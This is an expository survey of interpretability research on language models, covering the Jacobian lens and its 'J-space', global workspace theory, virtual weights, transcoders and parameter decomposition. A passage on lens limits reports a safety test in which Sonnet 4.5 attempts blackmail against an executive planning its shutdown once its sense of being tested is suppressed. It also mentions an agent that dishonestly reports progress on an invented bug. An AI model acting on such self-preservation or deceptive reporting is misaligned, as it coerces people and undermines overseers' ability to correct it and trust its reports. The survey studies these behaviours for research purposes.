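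The contrast is sharper for the character count. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of fixed width, number words were almost absent from the lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model had to say how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

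The model therefore seems to have two representations of the count. One guides line breaks and may be a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the other is close to the number words and supplies answers. This supports Harding's view that we should ask whether a model represents something for a particular task.

The researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its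 working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

The researchers conclude that only flexible tasks, not automatic ones, need the J-space. But the tasks the model could still do mostly require choosing among options or copying from a text, while those it failed mostly require producing new words. Removing directions that promote words could cause this pattern even if the tasks didn't differ in flexibility. The swaps of languages and counts are better evidence because they changed a few specific concepts without affecting the model's fluency.

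The researchers also suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "independent of the J-space", which would make the conclusion true by definition. The conclusion is informative only if we can decide beforehand which tasks are automatic, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no general way to do this.

Another experiment tested the link between reporting and reasoning by training a model's reports and then measuring its behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained model at 0.25, so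 the new behaviour depended on those directions. Nanda points out that other theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training, so its success is little evidence for this theory.

### Connections with the weights

If many later steps use the J-space, the model's weights should be unusually responsive to it. The researchers passed single directions through the next MLP and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as those from random directions. Directions written by individual neurons produced outputs about as long as those from random directions. The measure is approximate because a real activation contains many other things that could change the MLP's response.

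A small group of attention heads also copies lens vectors from one position to another with little distortion. When the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, the next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. The effect was much larger in an experiment where they added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the activations of an earlier message and asked the model what it detected. Disabling the same heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

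Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, write in another of the invited commentaries that some of this is to be expected. A lens built from effects on later outputs should find directions with large effects, whether or not those directions share a mechanism. The scores for attention heads are also averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space, or carry it imperfectly.

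### What a lens made of words can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a word that the model splits into several tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers built a partial remedy, the template lens, by averaging activations at points where a given word would come next and comparing them with the averages for other words. Using the template lens to swap the composers Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

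Nanda's experiments show that which states belong to the J-space depends partly on how a company chose to divide text into tokens, a choice separate from how the model reasons. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens often ranked highly after ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looked like prose. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay. A model without such tokens might respond to ambiguity in the same way, but this could go unnoticed because no single token expresses it.

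There is also a risk of circularity, because the lens returns words for any state it is applied to, so its output cannot show that a model reasons in words. The researchers suggest that verbal states may have a special role because writing tokens is the only way a language model can act, but non-verbal states that tend to lead to certain words would look much the same through the lens. The failed swaps with numbers illustrate the difficulty, since either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or its states for them do not line up with the number tokens.

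The test that split each vector in two is a partial answer, since the remainder had little effect by itself. But the questions in that test depended on concepts with one-word names. For concepts without such names, the important part might be in the remainder.

Editing the vectors for words can also have a simpler effect than the one intended. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. While the model read the prompt, the lens ranked words such as "fake" and "fictional" highly. Researchers then removed the vectors for these and similar words. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The researchers conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that the edit may mainly have stopped the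 model from writing those words, which would change its later reasoning anyway, though he still expects some of the effect to be real.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory based on networks of neurons with long connections.

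In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a testable, mechanistic version of their theory. They note that this workspace-like division emerged from training without anyone designing it, and they find good evidence of global availability and early signs of self-monitoring. But brains sustain the contents of the workspace through loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. They allow that successive layers, and the tokens a model writes and then reads back, may partly make up for the lack of loops. They also expect information to enter a workspace all at once or not at all. The abrupt switching between countries fits this expectation, though the researchers added that result after seeing a first draft of the commentary.

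Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can imply. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they think the paper strongly supports it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced, partly because nobody yet knows how a concept gets into the J-space. The strongest claim is that the stream connects specialised modules, as in the original theory. The paper offers no evidence of such modules, as its authors acknowledge.

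This assessment seems right. The swaps show that a model can use the same state in several ways, but they do not show that a single mechanism is responsible. Nanda prefers to speak of a working memory for intermediate results, which explains most of the findings without a comparison to the brain.

### Access is not experience

In 1995 Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when we feel pain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes claims only about access and takes no position on experience.

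Inferring from a workspace that a model has experiences requires a theory. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace, and they expect the further question about experience to dissolve as the science improves. But they stress that Claude lacks a body and any lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain and recommend only a modest increase in the probability that language models have experiences. Researchers developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, so it may leave out conditions that all people meet, such as having a living body.

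In one experiment, researchers suppressed the J-space in layers 38 to 54 while Claude models described their own stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently, but they used far less language about feeling and sensation and described their processing in mechanical terms. The same thing happened when they described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, and when they wrote stories. This suggests that the J-space supports writing about anyone's experience, not just the model's own. The change in the models' self-descriptions is therefore not good evidence that they had experiences to report.

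## Reading connections from products of weights

The Jacobian lens averages over many passages because the layers between a state and the output respond differently to different texts. Part of a component's effect bypasses those layers, because any later component can read its output directly from the residual stream. The strength of this direct link depends only on the two components' weights, so we can calculate it without running the model.

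Suppose a neuron in layer 1 writes the vector (2, 1) and a neuron in layer 3 reads with the vector (1, 3). Elhage and colleagues call their inner product, 2 + 3 = 5, a virtual weight. When the first neuron has an activation of 0.5, it directly adds 2.5 to the second neuron's input. Normalisation changes this amount from text to text, but it rescales all the links into the second neuron by the same factor.

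Multiplying one layer's reading matrix by an earlier layer's writing matrix gives all the virtual weights between them. For two MLPs in the small transformer described at the start, the product has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change any of these entries, because the rotations of the two matrices cancel. Virtual weights therefore don't depend on the stream's coordinates, which have no fixed meaning.

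### Models as tables

The simplest product, the unembedding times the embedding, gives a table of how much each token directly raises the score of every possible next token, for example how much "Barack" raises the score of "Obama".

Each attention head in a one-layer model has two such tables. One describes which earlier tokens the current token attends to, and the other describes which next tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. Elhage and colleagues used these tables to explain a kind of mistake. Suppose a head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The first table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the second links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The second table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

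With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to knowing how to query a large database. The mechanism isn't mysterious, but it is too large for anyone to hold in mind.

### Transcoders

MLPs are harder to read from products of weights, because a nonlinear function sits between their input and output weights and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider network that researchers train to imitate an MLP with only a few units active at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used the encoder-decoder structure and sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder, but trained the transcoder to predict the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

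Each transcoder feature reads one direction, a row of the encoder matrix, and writes one direction, a column of the decoder matrix. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is therefore the activation of i times the inner product of the vector that i writes and the vector that j reads. Only the activation depends on the text, since the inner product is computed from the weights alone.

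Multiplying the embedding by a feature's reading vector shows which tokens directly activate it. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a harder test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify a feature without seeing any text that activated it. They followed its links back to semicolons, an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1973, and correctly guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. However, they chose which links to follow using activations from the hidden texts, so they did not rely on the weights alone.

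*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so. Its method, WeightLens, finds tokens with unusually strong links to a feature, then runs those tokens through the model and keeps the ones that activate the feature. It produced descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These descriptions were about as good as those based on large collections of text, or better. The method misses features that depend on context, which are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

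A transcoder may also imitate an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many of the features were close copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers. Most of the other features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

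Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The features that copy neurons were enough to reach this similarity, while the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Virtual weights between those remaining features may therefore describe the transcoder better than the model. Transcoders do separate some things that neurons mix together. Researchers found transcoder features that responded to 75.6% of a set of common two-word phrases, but found such neurons for almost none of them. It is uncertain whether the model represents those phrases separately.

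### Interference weights

Even with a perfect set of features, some virtual weights would be meaningless. Suppose a later layer only needs to copy each of the three features in superposition whose directions lie 120° apart in a plane. If it reads with the same three vectors, the virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, as it should be. But the virtual weight from each feature to either of the others is −0.5. Copying doesn't require these six links, which exist because three features share two dimensions.

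Such links are called interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied them in small networks that passed 100 sparse features through 20 dimensions. Two networks trained from different random starts had similar useful weights but unrelated interference weights. The useful weights were also larger in this simple task. In a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

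*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in an 18-layer language model, studied with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. One feature promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect.

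One solution is to study a narrow task, such as adding two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted answers that end in 5.

Another solution is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

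TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is an average over many texts. (The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.) The score is 2V if feature i always has an activation of 2 when feature j is active, and zero if the two are never active together.

Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the games feature's links much easier to interpret. But many tiny virtual weights received high scores, so the ranking depended more on the activation statistics than on the weights. The score also does not capture suppression. If feature i always switches feature j off, the two are never active together, so the link between them scores zero.

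The scores still contain useful information about what features do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that responded to the colour green and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Their TWERA links showed that one led mainly to numerical colour codes and the other to colour names. Suppressing the colour-name feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. In a small test on ten similar groups of features, a Claude model ranked the features by how likely each was to change an answer. When the model saw only example texts, the right feature's average position was 0.457, on a scale from 0 for first to 1 for last. Adding the links improved this modestly, to 0.381.

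### Every link in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer small enough to write out in full. It has one layer, a residual stream 256 numbers wide, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

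The model's inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, or 5,120 in total. Giving every pair of units its own number turns 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual ones:

| Link | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to output score, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to output score, through the four heads | 83.9 |
| Input to transcoder feature, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to transcoder feature, through the four heads | 83.9 |
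| Transcoder feature to output score | 16.8 |
| Pair of inputs to attention score, in the four heads | 104.9 |

Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Of the three paths to the output, the direct path gives the highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

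### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To decide which links matter, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how far it moves the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each token's score, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts, counting each token in proportion to its probability p. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the variance. The formula, which comes from Fisher information, approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

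For a weight w that affects the score of only one token, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is now the probability of that one token. If the source is a token, s is 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3. When their sources are present, the first has an effectiveness of about 0.0002 nats and the second about 0.1. The smaller weight is roughly 500 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a token that the rest of the model has almost ruled out.

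Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. For a weight to a single token's score, removal changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if that token is the right one. In the example with w = 1 and p = 0.3, the change is −0.21 when another token is right and +0.79 when this one is. The same weight therefore helps in some texts and hurts in others, and it helps on average only if its token is right more than 21% of the time.

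"utions" is never the correct next token after "IN", so the term sw never applies. For a positive weight, the logarithm is therefore always negative, and removing the weight can only lower the loss on the training text. Its effectiveness is also about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capital letters.

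### Why size is a poor guide

Large virtual weights can be helpful or misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights stayed near the top.

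A third feature is active at line breaks in computer code. Its largest direct weights come from positions in the text, but the position weights that reach it through attention almost exactly cancel these, so someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The direct weight from the newline token is small, and those from other blank characters are strongly negative. Turner and colleagues worked out that attention to nearby code pushes the feature towards activating on any blank character, and the negative weights stop it from activating on any except newlines.

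The most effective weights in the model are nearly all helpful. In a sample from all six groups, the most effective helpful weight in each group was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weights in the middle range of effectiveness are a mix of helpful and harmful, and many others do almost nothing.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss on new text by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights, rather than the least effective ones, raised the loss far more at every stage.

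### Too many links remain

The helpful weights still outnumber the original parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these have tiny effects, and some may look helpful only by chance. But even the smallest set that provides 90% of the total benefit would contain about 8 million virtual weights (2.4% of them), compared with 2.9 million weights in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

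Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the choice of units, and that a better way of scoring the weights would not help much. A table of links between individual tokens has to repeat a rule for every token the rule covers. If the units were languages or parts of speech, one link might replace thousands. Some researchers instead look for units by splitting the weights into components. Others train models in which most weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each weight does in such a model, without first choosing a behaviour to explain. Turner and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training makes models easier to read but less capable.

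Their own model is also an unusually easy case, with one layer and no normalisation, and it was still improving when training stopped. Some of its transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the scores leave out whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. These two problems do not affect the "utions" example, which involves only tokens and the direct path between them. Measuring helpfulness for every weight required too much computation even in this model, so larger models will need substitutes that require less, such as TWERA.

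The experiments removed the virtual weight for "IN" → "utions" from the expanded version of the model, where each link has its own number. Changing the real model's matrices to remove it would generally change other links too, because all the links pass through the same 256 dimensions.

### What the weights leave out

Only part of the formula ½ w² E[s²p(1 − p)] can be computed from the weights alone. The virtual weight w is a product of matrices and is the same for every text. The average depends on how often the source is active and how plausible the target is at those moments, so computing it requires a collection of texts. Two researchers who study the same model with different texts may therefore disagree about which virtual weights matter. If the model had to continue documents in which "utions" often followed "IN", its most conspicuous interference weight would become useful without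 any change to the matrices.

A language model learns to imitate its training text, so we could use text it generates instead of a collection of text. But generating text requires running the model, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid.

The dependence on text also matters for safety. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A link that does nothing in ordinary text could have a large effect on such an input. Removing it would make the model's normal behaviour easier to understand, but could hide a weakness that an attacker would use. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, though they say they are not fully convinced.

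## Dividing the weights into working parts

Virtual weights describe how the parts of a model affect one another, but someone has to choose the parts first. Training produces only a long list of numbers. The obvious divisions into neurons, heads and layers come from the model's designers and often don't match single steps of the computation. Several heads may carry out one step together, for example. A neuron-by-neuron description of the model would be far longer than necessary.

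Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts. It treats all the weights as one vector and writes this vector as a sum of others, called parameter components. For example, the weights (3, 1, 2) are the sum of (3, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the model needs only the first component to process a text, it should give the same output with the weights (3, 0, 1). In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

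They illustrate the aim with a model that knows the sky is blue. The weights responsible might be spread across many neurons and layers, but together they would still form one vector. Deleting that vector should change the output when the model uses this fact and have no effect otherwise. A similar test would show whether "Paris is the capital of France" has its own weights.

### From gradients to random deletion

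In the earlier example, three features have directions 120° apart in a plane. A matrix that writes them has one column for each feature, so its rows are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). A text with only the first feature uses only the first column, so we could set the other two to zero without changing the result. Splitting the matrix by columns gives three rank-one components, and this text needs only one of them. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find all three, because they produce at most as many components as the matrix's rank, which is two.

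Braun and colleagues trained a network of this kind with five features in two dimensions. For each input, their method used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It kept the k components with the largest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. The five columns it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short.

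This attribution-based method was impractical for larger networks. Every component took as much memory as the whole model, researchers had to guess k in advance, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of deleting a component. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the large components with rank-one matrices, each confined to one of the model's weight matrices. They call these subcomponents because several may work together as one component. They also replaced the gradients and the fixed k with a learned score for each subcomponent, and tested the scores by deleting random amounts of the low-scoring subcomponents. With these changes, the recovered columns were within about 3% of the correct length.

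*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also corrected an earlier result. Braun and colleagues had studied a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and had split its output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. The new method found that nearly every input used the whole matrix, which is therefore a single component of rank 50. The earlier split probably came from a bad choice of k. Researchers could recognise the mistake because they had built the network and had some idea of what it should contain, but they don't have that advantage with a language model.

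Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to language models by letting the score depend on context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more than the first for predicting what follows "manager", even if a subcomponent responds to both in the same way. They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found only 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP responded to Bryant's names and one to "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other examples.

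Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores these facts. But the change may instead have stopped the model from recognising the names. Asking the model which city Bryant played for would help distinguish these possibilities. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when the prompt asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the change did not remove every link between Woods and golf.

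### The adversarial method

In 2026, a larger team that included the same three researchers decomposed the four-layer transformer described at the start. Bushnaq and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, which holds whatever the subcomponents leave out. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to give every subcomponent a score g at each token position, from 0 if the model can do without it to 1 if the model needs it. This score is the subcomponent's causal importance. The remainder always scores 0.
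3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with a score of 1 stays intact, one with a score of 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength, and one with a score of 0 may keep any amount.
4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's.
5. Choose some values of r at random, and find others by a search that tries to make the divergence as large as possible.
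6. Adjust the subcomponents and the scoring network to keep the divergence small, with a penalty that pushes the scores towards zero.

The search in step 5 is the main addition to the stochastic method, and makes this one "adversarial".

A second new penalty discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is needed s times in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s), which grows slightly faster than s. One subcomponent needed eight times gives 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two subcomponents needed four times each give a total of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty. The penalty on scores alone doesn't favor splitting them, because the total number of uses is eight in both cases.

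### Why deleting everything at once is too weak a test

Suppose that on some text, component A adds 5 to the score for "Rome" and component B subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so if the only test were to delete all the supposedly unimportant components together, A and B could both be given an importance of 0. But deleting B alone raises the score for "Rome" by 5, and deleting A alone lowers it by 5. The model uses both components, and a description that omits them would fail as soon as someone edited one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that deleting unimportant components in any combination, fully or partially, preserve the output.

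Random masks reveal this problem but underestimate it. If r is random for both components, the average error is about 1.7, while the worst possible error is 5. The gap widens with more components. Suppose there are 100 independent pairs, and in each pair one component adds 1 to a score and the other subtracts 1. The errors under random masks mostly cancel and typically total about 4, but a search for the worst mask can delete the subtracting component of every pair and produce an error of 100.

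The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that explains nothing about how the model works. We could invent a separate component for every training text, choose it to give the right output for that text, and score it 0 on every other text. A final component could absorb the difference, so that they all still add up to the model's weights. This look-up table would pass a test that kept only the component for the current text. It fails the stricter test, which restores some of the other components, because they disturb the output.

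The requirement doesn't always determine which components get high scores. If components A and B both promote "Paris" and either is enough, deleting both loses the answer, so at least one must have a high score. But a decomposition that scores A at 1 and B at 0 passes every test, because the masks never delete A. Swapping the two scores works equally well. A score of 0 therefore means the model can do without a component as long as the important ones stay, though that component may still contribute to the answer.

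A test of every combination can also be too strict. Interference from unused parts mostly cancels, but a search could delete the parts whose errors are negative and keep the rest, so that the remaining errors no longer cancel, even though the model uses none of these parts. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same values of r for all the texts in a batch, so that it has to find faults that affect many texts.

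### A small language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-weight model, but left out the embedding and unembedding. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, the model needed about 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token position.

When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents allowed from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently. Allowing more subcomponents therefore did not produce ever finer divisions. Transcoders, the sparse networks that imitate MLPs, used nearly all the features they were given. A transcoder can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, but narrow subcomponents would interfere with one another's outputs when the masks restored them.

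The next table shows how well parts of the decomposition predict ordinary text. The last column gives the share of the original model's training that was enough to reach the same loss:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents that score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
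| Only subcomponents that score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Language models learn their most basic regularities early and spend most of training on small improvements, so an increase from 2.71 to 2.94 can correspond to a large share of training. With only the subcomponents that score above 0, the model predicts no better than it did after about an eighth of its training. The omitted parts may include much of what it learned later.

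Masks found by searching for harmful ones did more damage. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a good decomposition needs, but suggest that it should at least survive the deletions people would make in practice. That is a reasonable standard for editing, but a safety argument that certain weights are irrelevant would need a stronger one.

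### One behaviour spread over several heads

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, that head is in the second layer and gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the layer do the same less strongly. Earlier researchers usually studied each head separately, but a subcomponent of the query or key matrix can span all six heads in the layer.

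Dividing these matrices also divides the attention scores. Each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent contributes a product of three numbers:

- how strongly the query subcomponent reads the stream at the current token
- how strongly the key subcomponent reads it at the earlier token
- how well the vectors they write match in that head.

The third number, the match, depends on the distance between the tokens, because rotary encoding turns each vector by an angle that depends on its token's position. Suppose the two readings are 2 and 3. If the match is 0.5 at a distance of one token, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the match is −0.1 at a distance of 20 tokens, the pair subtracts 0.6.

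Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent needed at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent needed at 99.8%. In several heads, the two matched best at short distances. Deleting the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while deleting other query subcomponents had no visible effect. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism for determining which positions they attend to. They seem to copy different information from those positions, since they mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, though the evidence for this is weaker.

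Another query subcomponent in the same layer, which responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", can have a strong reading without a high score. In "she is", its reading of the verb is strong but its score is usually 0. The score is high in "it is" and "there is" because a query affects the output only if it matches a key, and this one matches keys for words such as "it" and "there". The reading is like the result of a probe, while the score is closer to Yetman's role condition. The mechanism is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

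### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and computed new scores for this one prediction. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each remaining subcomponent directly affects later ones.

The strongest path begins at "princess". The first layer's MLP reads the word and writes information associated with women. Attention in the last layer, which usually attends to the previous token, copies this information to the position of "lost", and an output subcomponent there promotes "her". When the researchers deleted this output subcomponent from the original model, the top prediction became "his". A second path begins at "lost", where the third layer's MLP detects a verb that a pronoun may follow.

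These two paths looked like a complete explanation only when the researchers tested the scores just by deleting everything unimportant at once. Under that test, six subcomponents were enough, and they matched the paths almost exactly. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the original model's. But when a search restored a harmful selection of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the researchers included the search while computing the scores, they needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the same kind of search was 0.443.

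The six subcomponents can produce "her", but the model also contains parts that promote other words and parts that counteract them. Leaving out both groups makes the prediction look simpler than it is, as with two components that cancel. The six subcomponents can also do better than the whole model because the choice of which parts to keep favours "her". Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much other research that finds circuits by deleting everything else.

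They repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown". This took 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also used for the princess sentence. When they tested only joint deletion, six were again enough to predict "his". The ones that carried information from "prince" responded to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six, the model predicted "his", so it may use male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

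Such a graph is still an incomplete explanation because it shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but not the rule that relates them, so no one could use it to calculate the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not try to interpret all 150 subcomponents.

### Editing one subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their understanding by changing how the model completes emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted it to write a surprised face, ":o", every time. Replacing every token after a colon would have spoiled ordinary sentences, so the edit had to depend on whether the colon began an emoticon.

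In the third layer's MLP, six subcomponents responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers edited one of them, keeping the vector it reads along but replacing the vector it writes along with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o". The subcomponent's reading was negative for emoticons, so the multiple had to be negative too. For example, if the reading is −3 and the unembedding vector is (0, 1), writing along (0, −2) adds (0, 6) to the stream and raises the score for "o".

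The edit worked but had some effect on other predictions. The researchers compared it with LoRA training on the same matrix. With ten examples, LoRA caused less disturbance near emoticons than the manual edit but more in the rest of the text. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a case that favoured manual editing, since the model had several subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

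ROME also changes a matrix by adding a rank-one matrix, but it calculates the input direction from the prompts whose outputs someone wants to change. Here the decomposition had already found a suitable direction, and the researchers could predict the result before making the edit. This is better evidence of understanding than a successful edit alone. However, the new vector may have been strong enough to outweigh the other five subcomponents, so the result does not show that emoticon predictions originally depended on this subcomponent.

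### Comparison with transcoders

The adversarial decomposition increased loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts when each was trained by its usual method. This comparison favours the decomposition because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each MLP's output separately. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained other transcoders on the final output too.

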